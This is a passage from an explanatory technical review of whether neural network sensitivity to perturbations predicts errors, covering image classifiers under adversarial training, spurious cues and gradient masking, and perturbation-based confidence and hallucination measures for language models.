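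Another problem with *S* is that its formula measures only changes in the average logit, which can't affect a prediction by themselves. If noise raises all ten logits by 3, their average rises by 3, but softmax gives the same probabilities as before. If noise instead raises the logit for "7" by 3 and lowers the one for "9" by 3, the probabilities change but the average doesn't. *S* can still work as an indirect measure if networks that amplify noise in the average logit also amplify it in the differences between logits. The experiments may not have followed the formula exactly, though. Forouzesh and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.38 for a version of *S* calculated after softmax, but the formula should always give zero for that version, because probabilities add up to 1 and so their average can't change.

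The two studies disagree about where to measure sensitivity. Forouzesh and colleagues found that the Jacobian norm had a correlation of 0.41 with the test loss when calculated from the logits and 0.12 when calculated from the probabilities. Novak and colleagues found the probabilities more predictive, but they were predicting the gap between training and test accuracy. The scale of the logits affects the test loss but not this gap. It also affects measures taken before and after softmax differently. If a two-class network gives an image a confidence of 99%, doubling its logits quadruples *S* but cuts the Jacobian norm of the probabilities to about a fiftieth, because the confidence rises to 99.99%. A measure taken before softmax therefore has an advantage in predicting the loss.

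Forouzesh and colleagues also predicted the test loss before training. For a fully connected ReLU network with *D* inputs, *M* layers of *H* neurons and random weights with a variance of 1, they derive

$$S=\frac{D}{K}\left(\frac{H}{2}\right)^{M}\sigma_\varepsilon^2$$

A four-layer network with 500 neurons per layer and a five-layer network with 165 should be about equally sensitive, since 250⁴ and 82.5⁵ are both close to 3.8 billion. After training, the two did have the same sensitivity and test loss. Five-layer networks with 100 to 140 neurons per layer were less sensitive and had lower test loss.

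This method has little practical use because it requires initial weights with the same variance at every width. Common initialisation schemes use smaller weights in wider layers, which makes the starting sensitivity the same at every width, so the method can't compare networks of different widths. The formula also implies that, at a given depth, wider networks should do worse. But among the 2,160 networks that Novak and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, one with the largest number of parameters had the best test accuracy.

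### A less sensitive network with more errors

Adversarial training provides the clearest counterexample. Zhang and colleagues trained one VGG-16 network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on an equal mix of ordinary and adversarial images. Adversarial training reduced response sensitivity throughout the network. The table compares the two networks, with the sensitivity ratio measured at the last convolutional layer, before its ReLU.

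| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity ratio under the strongest attack | 1.88 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy on clean images | 91.1% | 85.1% |
| Accuracy with the mildest random noise | 82.7% | 84.9% |
| Accuracy with the strongest random noise | 39.9% | 79.5% |
| Accuracy under the strongest attack | 0.1% | 37.2% |

On clean images, the less sensitive network had an error rate of 14.9%, compared with 8.9% for the more sensitive one. For a ResNet-18 on 200 ImageNet classes, the less sensitive version also did worse on clean images, with an accuracy of 63.4% compared with 73.0%. Choosing the less sensitive model for its accuracy would have been a mistake for clean images in both cases, but correct for CIFAR-10 images with even mild noise.

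One plausible reason is that adversarial training makes the network rely less on informative features that a small perturbation can erase. The network's training task is also harder, so it may fit the clean training images less well. The comparison would then fail to meet Novak and colleagues' condition of equal training accuracy.

However, lower sensitivity doesn't always reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training for changes in the activations of the most sensitive 10% of neurons. Sensitivity fell further, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 85.1% to 86.0%, and accuracy under attack also improved. Penalising a random 10% of neurons lowered clean accuracy to 83.5%. Of the three main networks, the most sensitive was the most accurate on clean images, followed by the least sensitive and then the one in between.

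### Ordinary corruptions and deliberate attacks

Noise, blur and fog test how a network copes with typical disturbances, while an attack tests it against the worst disturbance the attacker can find. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, adversarial training improved robustness to both noise and attacks. But *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a case in which improving robustness to one kind of disturbance, typical or worst-case, reduced robustness to the other.

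They studied class selectivity, which measures how strongly a neuron prefers one class. If μ_max is a neuron's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for the others, its selectivity is

$$\text{SI}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

A neuron with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5, and one that responds equally to all classes has a selectivity of 0. Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised selectivity, so they could control it directly instead of comparing networks that happened to differ in it.

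Reducing selectivity in a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet raised average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, with gains on all 15 types of corruption. The same change made the network more vulnerable to attacks and increased its Jacobian norm. The more sensitive networks therefore made fewer errors on corrupted images. They also tended to be more accurate on clean images, but their advantage on corrupted images remained when Leavitt and Morcos controlled for clean accuracy.

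The Jacobian norm probably failed here because it describes the response to extremely small changes. Fog or blur changes an image substantially and may move it in directions that barely affect the network's output, whereas an attack moves it in the directions that affect the output most.

Selectivity had no clear effect on accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that people chose because a network misclassified them. Resistance to corruptions or attacks therefore does not necessarily predict errors on naturally difficult images.

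### Estimating error rates on unlabelled data

A tester with a new set of unlabelled images may want to know which of several models will do best on it, or how many errors a particular model will make. Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, addressed both questions by rotating each image by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and separately by removing its colour. They score each pair of predictions with a measure called effective invariance:

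$$\text{EI}=\begin{cases}\sqrt{p\,p'} & \text{if the predicted class stays the same}\\ 0 & \text{if it changes}\end{cases}$$

Here *p* and *p′* are the softmax confidences on the original and altered images. If a network predicts "dog" for both, with confidences of 90% and 40%, the score is 0.6. The model's score is the average over all images.

Deng and colleagues tested 150 ImageNet models, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, on the standard test images and on shifted sets such as sketches and artworks. They stretched the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, then calculated the correlation between average score and accuracy. It was about 0.91 or higher for rotation on the main test sets, and at least 0.84 for colour removal.

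The relationship was less consistent on the hardest images. On ImageNet-A and heavily blurred images, 83 of the models had accuracy below 20%. Models trained on extra data followed a clear trend, but most of the others were scattered at low accuracy.

Deng and colleagues also tested a simpler measure, the distance between the two sets of class probabilities, which captures only how much the output changes. On standard ImageNet images, a smaller distance went with higher accuracy, as expected, with a correlation of −0.86. On three shifted test sets, the correlations were between −0.30 and 0.13. An uncertain network spreads its probabilities almost evenly over the classes, so the distance stays small even when the predicted class changes. Effective invariance avoids this problem by giving low scores to low confidence and to changed predictions. Average confidence alone did not correlate strongly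 with accuracy on the shifted sets either, so the successful measure depends on combining confidence with stability.

For each of the six models they tested, Deng and colleagues compared the average score with accuracy across corrupted versions of ImageNet, and found correlations above 0.90. Some of this correlation must reflect the strength of the corruption, as in the *Themis* experiments. The score can still be used to estimate a model's overall error rate, as long as the relationship also holds for the new kind of change.

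Kalita and Singh put stability measures through two harder tests. The first compared them with accuracy on clean images, which a developer usually knows. Across 13 image models, including modern convolutional networks and transformers, the Spearman correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy on corrupted images was 0.99. After controlling for clean accuracy, the correlation between their consistency score and accuracy on corrupted images was only 0.08.

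The second comparison was with the confidence-based estimator of Garg and colleagues. This method uses labelled images to find a confidence threshold such that the share of images below it equals the model's error rate on those images. If the model misclassifies 10% of the labelled images and 10% have a confidence below 60%, the threshold is 60%. If 25% of the new images then fall below 60%, the estimated error rate is 25%. Kalita and Singh found that the estimates for corrupted CIFAR-10 images were off by an average of 4.9 percentage points. When they replaced confidence with the consistency score, the average error rose to 12.4 points, worse than the 9.1 points they got by estimating the error rate from the model's average confidence.

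*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* describes an estimator that doesn't use stability. Its reference is the class frequencies in the training data, not those in the detector's predictions. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, and they were more robust than a competing method's as the detector's predictions shifted. A 10-point error is still large if the true rate is only a few per cent.

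### Which comparisons are fair

Comparing two models by sensitivity is reasonable if they perform the same task, have the same training accuracy and receive the same perturbation, but the comparison may still not rank them correctly. Kalita and Singh report accuracy and consistency for four convolutional networks and three vision transformers on four datasets. The table gives the Spearman correlation between accuracy and consistency across the seven models on each dataset, calculated from their figures.

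| Dataset | Range of accuracy | Correlation of consistency with accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 84.1% to 95.1% | 1.00 |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 94.5% to 98.2% | 0.94 |
| Intel scenes | 91.1% to 93.2% | 0.34 |
| OCTMNIST (retinal scans) | 57.1% to 65.6% | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-10, ranking the seven models by consistency gave the same order as ranking them by accuracy. On the scenes, the models were so close in accuracy that their order may be partly chance. The retinal scans are a bigger problem for consistency as a predictor, because the models' accuracies differed by up to 8.5 points and consistency was unrelated to their order. With only seven models, none of these correlations is precise.

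The consistency score is much worse at predicting accuracy across tasks. ResNet-50 had similar scores on the retinal scans (0.945) and CIFAR-10 (0.936), but its accuracy was 62.3% on the scans and 88.3% on CIFAR-10.

Some tasks also require high sensitivity. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) discusses a graph-searching task in which changing one word in the question changes the entire answer. A model that barely reacts to that word can't be right both before and after the change. The parity task described earlier is similar.

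This is a practical concern with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) proves that transformers can represent highly sensitive functions, but that on long inputs, tiny changes to the weights tend to make these functions much less sensitive. Training is therefore unlikely to find them. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) found that even before training, when their weights are random, transformers are on average less sensitive than LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. A transformer's lower sensitivity may therefore reflect its architecture more than what it has learned.

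Two networks can also have the same Jacobian norm even if one responds strongly to a single kind of change and the other responds moderately to many. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) therefore counts how many independent directions an image model is sensitive to. It hypothesizes that a model needs many such directions to represent which properties belong to which object, so sensitivity to more directions would be a strength.

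Unequal training can make a poor model look stable. Kalita and Singh trained the final layer of a CIFAR-10 network for only 50 steps. The network had 79.3% accuracy and a consistency score of 0.945, compared with 92.1% and 0.955 when fully trained. The undertrained version made more than two and a half times as many errors, but its average confidence was only 25.5%, so a perturbation could not lower it much. Developers can detect this by checking accuracy on the labelled training images.

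Giving two models the same perturbation is difficult. An attack of fixed strength is tailored to each network's weaknesses, so two networks under the same attack usually receive different images. Even an ordinary change, such as a rotation, can have very different effects depending on the images. In Kalita and Singh's experiments, a rotation of two degrees changed 9.8% of the convolutional networks' predictions on CIFAR-10 but none on the retinal scans, which were so small that the rotation left every pixel where it was.

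The choice of perturbation can also change which model looks more stable. Kalita and Singh ranked their models using all six image changes, then using only some of them. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.44 with one change, 0.68 with three and 0.88 with five.

A model's measured sensitivity also depends on the images used. Novak and colleagues measured the Jacobian norm along a path through image space that passed through three training images. The norm dropped sharply near each of them but stayed roughly level along random paths far from any real image. Measuring one model on familiar images and another on unfamiliar ones could therefore make the first look more stable even if the two were identical.

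## Errors that sensitivity does not reveal

A network can misclassify an image even when blurring it, rotating it or adding noise barely changes its neurons' activations. Ranking images by sensitivity puts these errors near the bottom of the list, where a tester is least likely to look. The network may assign high confidence to the wrong class, ignore a detail that determines the true class, or rely on a cue that the perturbation leaves intact. Developers can also train a network to have low sensitivity without making it more accurate.

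### Confident errors

Novak and colleagues compared the Jacobian norm with the loss at 1,000 individual test images from each of four datasets. They used five networks per dataset, each of which classified all or nearly all of its training images correctly. The networks misclassified most of the images with the highest norms. But some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude lower than those of correctly classified images. Networks trained with a squared-error loss showed a similar but noisier pattern.

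Under the two-class formula, a confident error has the same norm as an equally confident correct answer, so it can have a much lower norm than a less confident correct answer. If a network gives the true class a probability of one in a million, the norm is about 0.000002 in the units used earlier. A correct prediction with 90% confidence has a norm of 0.18, 90,000 times as high.

Novak and colleagues suggested using the norm to choose images for labelling and to estimate confidence. Their results support using it to choose images, which only requires that high norms usually indicate errors. Estimating confidence also requires that low norms indicate correct answers, but some misclassified images had very low norms.

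A tester can estimate how common these errors are by labelling a random sample of low-sensitivity images. If the network misclassifies 1% of them, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. Finding the misclassified images is harder. Separately trained networks may disagree about an image that one of them confidently misclassifies, but comparing them doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. An image's distance to correctly classified training images, which CANARY uses, may also help.

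### Changes that the network ignores

A network that gives the same answer for every image has zero sensitivity and misses every change of class. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) gives this example and then a more realistic one. Some digit classifiers first turn every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. This step removes most small changes to the image, which makes the classifiers very stable. But if someone turns a 1 into a 4 by adding strokes with a brightness of 0.4, this step removes the strokes too. Every neuron then has the same activation as it had for the original 1, and the network still predicts "1". Researchers call this failure excessive invariance.

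It also occurs in networks without such a step. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built an invertible network, which can reconstruct an image exactly from its final activations. The last layer has as many units as the image has pixel values, but only 1,000 of them serve as logits for the ImageNet classes. The researchers combined the logits from one image with the remaining units from another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 class probabilities as the first. The network's error rate of 29.5% was close to ResNet-18's 30.4%. An approximate version of the attack also worked on an ordinary ResNet-152.

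Measuring sensitivity in the hidden layers would have detected these changes, because two different images always produce different activations in every layer of an invertible network. Ordinary networks lose information, for example when ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so their hidden neurons may not respond to such changes. Even when they do, the size of the response doesn't show whether the true class has changed, since shifting an image also changes many activations without changing its class.

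In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether making networks stable worsens the problem. For each of 100 handwritten digits, an algorithm found the most similar training image of a different class, allowing for slight rotations and shifts, and altered the digit to resemble it. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new class.

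The algorithm succeeded with 55 of the 100 digits when it tried to change as few pixels as possible. The successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The algorithm succeeded with 37 digits when it could change every pixel by up to 0.4. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within the same limit, and 88% of these edits succeeded.

The table shows how often networks agreed with the new human labels on the digits the algorithm had successfully altered. All six networks had 99% accuracy on unaltered digits.

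| Alteration | Ordinary network | Five networks designed to resist perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels changed | 80% | 27% to 58% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.3 | 33% | 0% to 19% |
| Every pixel changed by up to 0.4 | 51% | 8% to 27% |

The ordinary network did better than every resistant network on all three kinds of alteration. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against stronger attacks, the networks agreed less with the human labels.

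Another network in the same study has a mathematical guarantee. For at least 87% of the test digits, its prediction is correct and provably stays the same when every pixel changes by up to 0.4. On the 100 digits that the algorithm had altered within this limit, the network's predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but the human labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, they matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it assumes that the original label is still correct after the change. Someone who tested only whether the network's predictions were stable would have rated it very highly.

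Yang and colleagues found that the closest training digits from different classes differ by 0.737, but this doesn't rule out such failures. The image halfway between two of these digits differs from each by less than 0.37, so a network that classifies both correctly must change its prediction within 0.4 of at least one of them.

Tramèr and colleagues give a general argument for this trade-off. Suppose the smallest change that turns a particular image of a 3 into another digit has size 5, while shifting the 3 slightly, which doesn't alter its class, is a change of size 8. A network that is stable only for changes smaller than 5 may misclassify the shifted 3, while one that is stable for all changes up to 8 must misclassify the image that is no longer a 3. Avoiding both errors would require a distance measure that always places images of the same class closer together than images of different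 classes. They prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task.

The argument applies to a network's final predictions, not to its hidden neurons. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier research that found the opposite pattern in internal representations. In networks trained to resist attacks, it was hard to find images of different classes with nearly identical representations.

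To detect excessive invariance, a tester can change an input in ways that should alter its class and check whether the prediction changes. People must confirm the new class, so this test loses the main advantage of sensitivity, that it needs no labels. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks trained against strong attacks still did worse than the ordinary network.

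### Misleading cues

Doctors often treat pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung, with a chest tube. A network trained on X-rays can therefore learn to use the tube as a sign of the disease. It may then confidently miss the disease in untreated patients, who have no tube and most need the diagnosis. Slightly blurring or rotating the X-ray doesn't add a tube, so the wrong prediction can be very stable.

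Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied this task and four others in which a cue usually matches the correct class. They divided the test examples into groups by class and cue, let the network answer only when its confidence was above a threshold, and measured accuracy as they raised that threshold. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy often benefited little. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour and the misleading cue is gender, the network was wrong more often in that group when it was more confident.

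On MultiNLI, the network judges whether one sentence follows from another, and words such as "not" are the misleading cue. Keeping only the more confident half of all predictions reduced the error rate from 35% to 25% in the worst group and from 23% to 5% in the next-worst group.

Jones and colleagues studied confidence, not neuron sensitivity, but they got similar results with Monte Carlo dropout, which measures how the network responds to internal disturbances. This suggests that disturbing neurons doesn't necessarily expose a misleading cue.

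Making a network less sensitive can even increase its reliance on such cues. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, explain why using a linear model. If the model has weights θ and the correct output is *y*, the worst attack of size ε increases the error to

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\lvert y-\theta\cdot(x+\delta)\rvert=\lvert y-\theta\cdot x\rvert+\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_*$$

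The size of the weights, ‖θ‖\*, depends on how we measure the attack. For an ℓ2 attack, which is limited in total length, it is the length of the weight vector. Suppose a feature of the object and a feature of the background usually have the same value. A weight of 1 on the object and 0 on the background gives a length of 1. A weight of 0.5 on each produces the same prediction but a length of only 0.71, which reduces the damage from the attack by 29%. Adversarial training therefore favors using the background.

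If the attacker can instead change every feature by up to ε (an ℓ∞ attack), the relevant size is the sum of the absolute weights. That sum is 1 in both cases, so using the background has no advantage unless its feature has a larger scale and so needs a smaller weight.

Moayeri and colleagues tested this on 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained on ℓ2 attacks and ten on ℓ∞ attacks. They used ImageNet-9 images in which objects appear on new backgrounds, and compared accuracy on backgrounds from the same class with accuracy on random backgrounds. Nine of the ℓ2 networks and five of the ℓ∞ networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary networks. In one adversarially trained ResNet-50, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary version.

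They found the same pattern on Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds on land and water backgrounds. In 95% of the training images, the background matches the bird. All ten networks trained on ℓ2 attacks and six of the ten trained on ℓ∞ attacks had a larger accuracy gap between matching and mismatched backgrounds than the ordinary network did.

The study also measured sensitivity to the object and the background separately, by adding noise to one or the other and recording the loss of accuracy. Networks trained with stronger ℓ2 attacks were less sensitive to the object relative to the background, a shift that an overall sensitivity score would not show.

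Testing with ordinary noise and blur would not have revealed the problem either. Both affect the object and background alike, so the cue still matches the class. Relative to their accuracy on clean images, the adversarially trained networks did about as well as ordinary ones on corrupted images, but worse on ObjectNet, a collection of household objects photographed against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles.

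In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues tinted most images from five CIFAR-10 classes slightly red and most images from the other five slightly green. The more consistently the tint matched the class, the more accurate the network was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A misleading cue can therefore make a network look more robust.

Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) show how badly such a network can fail. They gave each class of digit its own background texture in the training images. A ResNet made no errors on these images, but when they paired the textures with digits at random, its error rate was 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing. To reduce these errors, they trained a second classifier to recognise the digit from the units that the main classifier didn't use, while training the network to prevent this. This pushes information about the digit into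 the logits, but it only lowered the error rate of their invertible network on the shuffled textures from 73.7% to 60.0%.

A tester can detect reliance on a cue by changing only that cue, for example by replacing the background and leaving the object alone. This is still a sensitivity test, but the tester has to know which cue to change. Jones and colleagues found that using group labels in training to equalise accuracy across groups largely solved the confidence problem, but developers often don't have those labels.

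### Training a network to be less sensitive

Suri and Evans used sensitivity as a training target. They added two penalties to the loss, one for large differences between a neuron's weights to different classes and one for any neuron that contributes a large share of the logits. Nearly all the last-layer neurons in the resulting network had high tolerance. The table compares this network with two other VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, using attacks that change each pixel by at most 8/255.

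| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Success rate of standard attack | Success rate of attacks on 16 single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial | 78.3% | 50.7% | 47.9% |
| Low sensitivity | 92.9% | 49.5% | 66.9% |

The training greatly reduced neuron sensitivity but left the error rate on clean images almost unchanged, at 7.1% compared with 7.0%, so lower sensitivity did not mean fewer ordinary errors in this network.

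The low-sensitivity network also appeared more robust than it was. Under the standard attack, it was slightly more robust than the adversarially trained network. But attacks on its 16 most sensitive neurons succeeded on 66.9% of images, and attacks on just four succeeded on 56.9%. The number of attempts probably doesn't explain the difference, because the standard attack had 20 restarts. Adversarial examples made for the ordinary network also often fooled the low-sensitivity network.

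One possible explanation is gradient masking. Standard attacks use the gradient of the loss to decide how to change each pixel, so they can fail when the gradient is tiny or misleading, even if adversarial examples exist. Suppose we multiply all of a network's logits by 100. The predictions and adversarial examples stay the same, but a margin of 2 becomes 200, so the runner-up's probability is about e^(−200) of the predicted class's. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, this rounds to zero, and an attack that relies on the gradient of the usual loss has no information about how to change the pixels.

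The same change can make a network look insensitive. In a two-class network with a margin of 2, multiplying the logits by 10 reduces the Jacobian norm of the probabilities by a factor of about five million. Tolerance also depends on scale, so a network trained directly for high tolerance can raise it without moving its decision boundary away from the images. Suri and Evans chose their two penalties to avoid this.

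The results for the final network are consistent with gradient masking but don't prove it. Suri and Evans suspect that attacks made for the ordinary network also work on the final one because the two have similar decision boundaries. Both explanations could be right, since a network can have an ordinary, vulnerable boundary while its gradients make the weak points hard to find.

Other defences have failed in this way. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a network's "obscurity" as the difference between its true loss under the worst possible attack and the loss measured with a particular attack. When they replaced gradients with estimates from many small random changes to the image, accuracy fell from 75% to below 10% for one CIFAR-10 defence and from 75% to zero for an ImageNet defence. They did not find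 a similar drop with adversarial training.

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, describe a way to test whether an attack is strong enough to evaluate a defence. They slightly modify the network so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example, then run the attack. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to show that the original network is robust. The original evaluations of 11 of 13 published defences failed this test. Someone who has trained a network for low sensitivity should also test it with attacks and measures not used in training.

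### Can hidden neurons reveal confident errors?

Huang and colleagues argue that hidden neurons can reveal errors that softmax confidence misses. Their examples are adversarial images and images with a backdoor trigger, a pattern that an attacker has trained the network to associate with a chosen class. Such images can activate sensitive neurons even when the softmax confidence is high.

Their main experiments didn't test this, because they left out adversarial images on the grounds that these don't represent real-world data.

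The evidence for ordinary images is also limited. On Fashion-MNIST with ResNet-20, the 2,000 most sensitive images included 1,240 errors, while the 2,000 least confident predictions included 1,014. At least 226 of the errors among the most sensitive images must therefore come from the other 8,000 predictions, which were more confident. But the network misclassified about a fifth of those 8,000 images, so many of the 226 may have had confidence only slightly above the cutoff.

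Huang and colleagues' networks were under-trained, which may also have put confidence at a disadvantage. *DeepGD* (2023), a paper on another method for selecting test images, warns that uncertainty scores are unreliable when they are based on the outputs of an insufficiently trained network.

There is better evidence that hidden layers can contain useful information that the output lacks. In Jacobsen and colleagues' invertible network, a classifier trained on the unused units recognised digits better than the logits did. But that classifier learned from labelled images which patterns correspond to which digits. The neuron sensitivity score only adds up the sizes of the changes, so it can't use the information in the hidden layers in the same way.

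Huang and colleagues also interpret low scores too optimistically. In their six-input example, they take a score of 0 to mean that the network has sufficient knowledge of the input. The digit classifier that turns faint strokes black would also score 0 if the brightness of those strokes changed slightly, but it would still mistake the 4 for a 1.

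## Sensitivity and wrong answers in language models

A language model produces an answer one token at a time, so a twelve-token answer takes twelve classifications, each over a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 tokens. A correct answer can be worded in different ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris", so researchers have no single label to compare the model's answer with. They use string matching or a second model to decide whether the answer is right, and they often call a fluent but false answer a hallucination.

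A token's probability is also harder to interpret than an image classifier's softmax confidence. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) points out that a token can have a low probability simply because several continuations are good. For example, a model that always answers Paris may still assign equal probability to starting with "Paris" and with "It's".

Most of this research studies the hidden state rather than single neurons. The hidden state is a vector at each token, usually of several thousand activations, that each block updates. The model computes the probabilities of the next token from the hidden state after the last block.

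### Pushing the final hidden state

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, start from a finished answer and test how firmly the model was committed to each token. They take the final hidden state *H*₀ that produced the token and calculate the gradient of the token's loss, −log *p*, with respect to *H*₀. This gradient points in the direction that lowers the token's probability fastest. They scale it to length 1, call it *d*, and push the hidden state along it in five steps:

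$$H_s=H_0+\varepsilon_s\,d,\qquad \varepsilon_s=4,\ 8,\ 12,\ 16,\ 20$$

After each push, they recalculate the logits and record the token's new probability, the new margin and the distance between the old and new distributions. They also record the smallest push that makes another token the most likely, which is a form of tolerance for the whole hidden state in one direction. With only two possible tokens, this tolerance would equal the margin divided by the length of the difference between their output weights. A margin of 5 and a length of 0.5 give a tolerance of 10, so the preferred token would change between the second push and the third. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) defines a similar safety margin, based on how far the final hidden state can move before the next-token probabilities change too much.

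A small neural network then turns these measurements into a probability that the whole answer is correct. Multiple-choice answers usually have one token. For longer answers, a convolutional network combines the measurements from all their tokens. Training does not change the language model.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained the classifier on a large collection of question-answering datasets and tested it on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and on the harder MMLU-Pro. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Qwen2.5-32B. The two main baselines were LitCab, which trains one layer to adjust the logits, and calibration tuning, which trains the language model to judge its own answers. The table gives averages over the four models, calculated from the published figures. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.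 For example, answers given with 80% confidence that are right 70% of the time have a gap of 10 points.

| Test | Calibration error: perturbation | LitCab | Calibration tuning | AUROC: perturbation | LitCab | Calibration tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 6.2 | 28.3 | 19.1 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| MMLU-Pro, multiple choice | 4.5 | 36.7 | 24.4 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| MMLU, written answers | 7.6 | 20.7 | 13.0 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

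The advantage is clear on multiple-choice questions but small on written answers, where calibration tuning had the higher AUROC on two of the four models. Some of the calibration errors reported for LitCab also look wrong. The average squared difference between confidence and outcome can't be smaller than the square of the calibration error. LitCab's calibration error on multiple-choice MMLU with Qwen2.5-32B is 43.2%, so the average squared difference should be at least 18.7%, but the reported value is 15.9%.

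The results also don't show that raw sensitivity predicts errors, because the classifier learned from labelled answers how to combine its inputs. One of the most important inputs was the entropy of the original distribution, which is computed without perturbation.

Pushing the final hidden state also can't add information about earlier layers, because the original logits already determine the result of every push. A single matrix converts the hidden state into logits, and the direction of the push depends only on that matrix, the chosen token and the original probabilities. Pushing may make information in the logits easier for a small classifier to use, but measuring how much it helps requires a comparison with a classifier trained only on the unperturbed measurements.

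### Sensitivity without labelled answers

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026) test raw sensitivity more directly in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*. They use the Jacobian lens to estimate which word the model's later layers are preparing to produce. They then add or subtract that word's direction in the last ten layers, in steps of 1% of the hidden state's length, up to 50%. The robustness margin is the smallest change that alters the meaning of the answer. It is closely related to tolerance and can be calculated without knowing whether the answer is correct.

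Wrong answers had smaller average margins than right ones for all three models on all five datasets. The table compares the margin with token entropy, the average entropy of the next-token probabilities. Each figure is the average AUROC over the three models, calculated from the published results.

| Dataset | Margin alone | Token entropy alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.735 | 0.813 | 0.828 |
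| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 0.701 | 0.817 | 0.828 |
| SciQ (school science) | 0.671 | 0.695 | 0.724 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 0.629 | 0.687 | 0.668 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.576 | 0.515 | 0.570 |

Raw sensitivity predicts errors here, but usually less well than entropy, which comes from a single run. Finding the margin takes up to 100 runs per question. Combining sensitivity with entropy required labelled answers. The combination predicted errors better than entropy alone in 11 of the 15 model-dataset pairs, but worse for all three models on MedQA.

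A margin that indicates a correct answer on one dataset may not do so on another. In each model, wrong answers to TruthfulQA, which repeat popular misconceptions, were harder to change than correct answers to MedQA, as measured by their average margin. For Llama-3.1-8B, the averages were 0.137 and 0.058.

Komanduri and colleagues also trained the models on facts about some of the entities in PopQA. Llama's accuracy on questions about these entities rose from 11.1% to 55.4%, and the average margin of the newly correct answers rose from 0.040 to 0.072. Answers that stayed wrong had almost the same margin as before. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were less convincing. Its average margin rose by 0.018 on the entities it was trained on and by 0.016 on the others, although its accuracy on the others barely changed. A model's answers can therefore become more stable even where its knowledge hasn't improved.

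### Adding noise to activations

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) ask a language model each question ten times, each time adding a different random vector to the feed-forward activations in roughly the top third of its layers. They then calculate the entropy of the ten final answers, which is zero if all ten agree and 0.61 if seven are "3" and three are "4".

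Language models normally choose tokens partly at random, so their answers vary even without added noise. Liu and colleagues turned this random choice off for Llama-2-7B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, so that only the added noise could change the answers. The answers still varied more when the majority answer was wrong, which is evidence that the model was more sensitive to noise on those problems.

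The main results compare ordinary random sampling with and without added noise. Noise raised the average AUROC in all 18 combinations of six models and three datasets, though in one case by only 0.0002. The average gain was 0.046 on GSM8K, 0.020 on a commonsense test and 0.011 on TriviaQA. The largest model had 13 billion parameters. The method doesn't train a classifier, but it uses validation questions to choose the strength of the noise.

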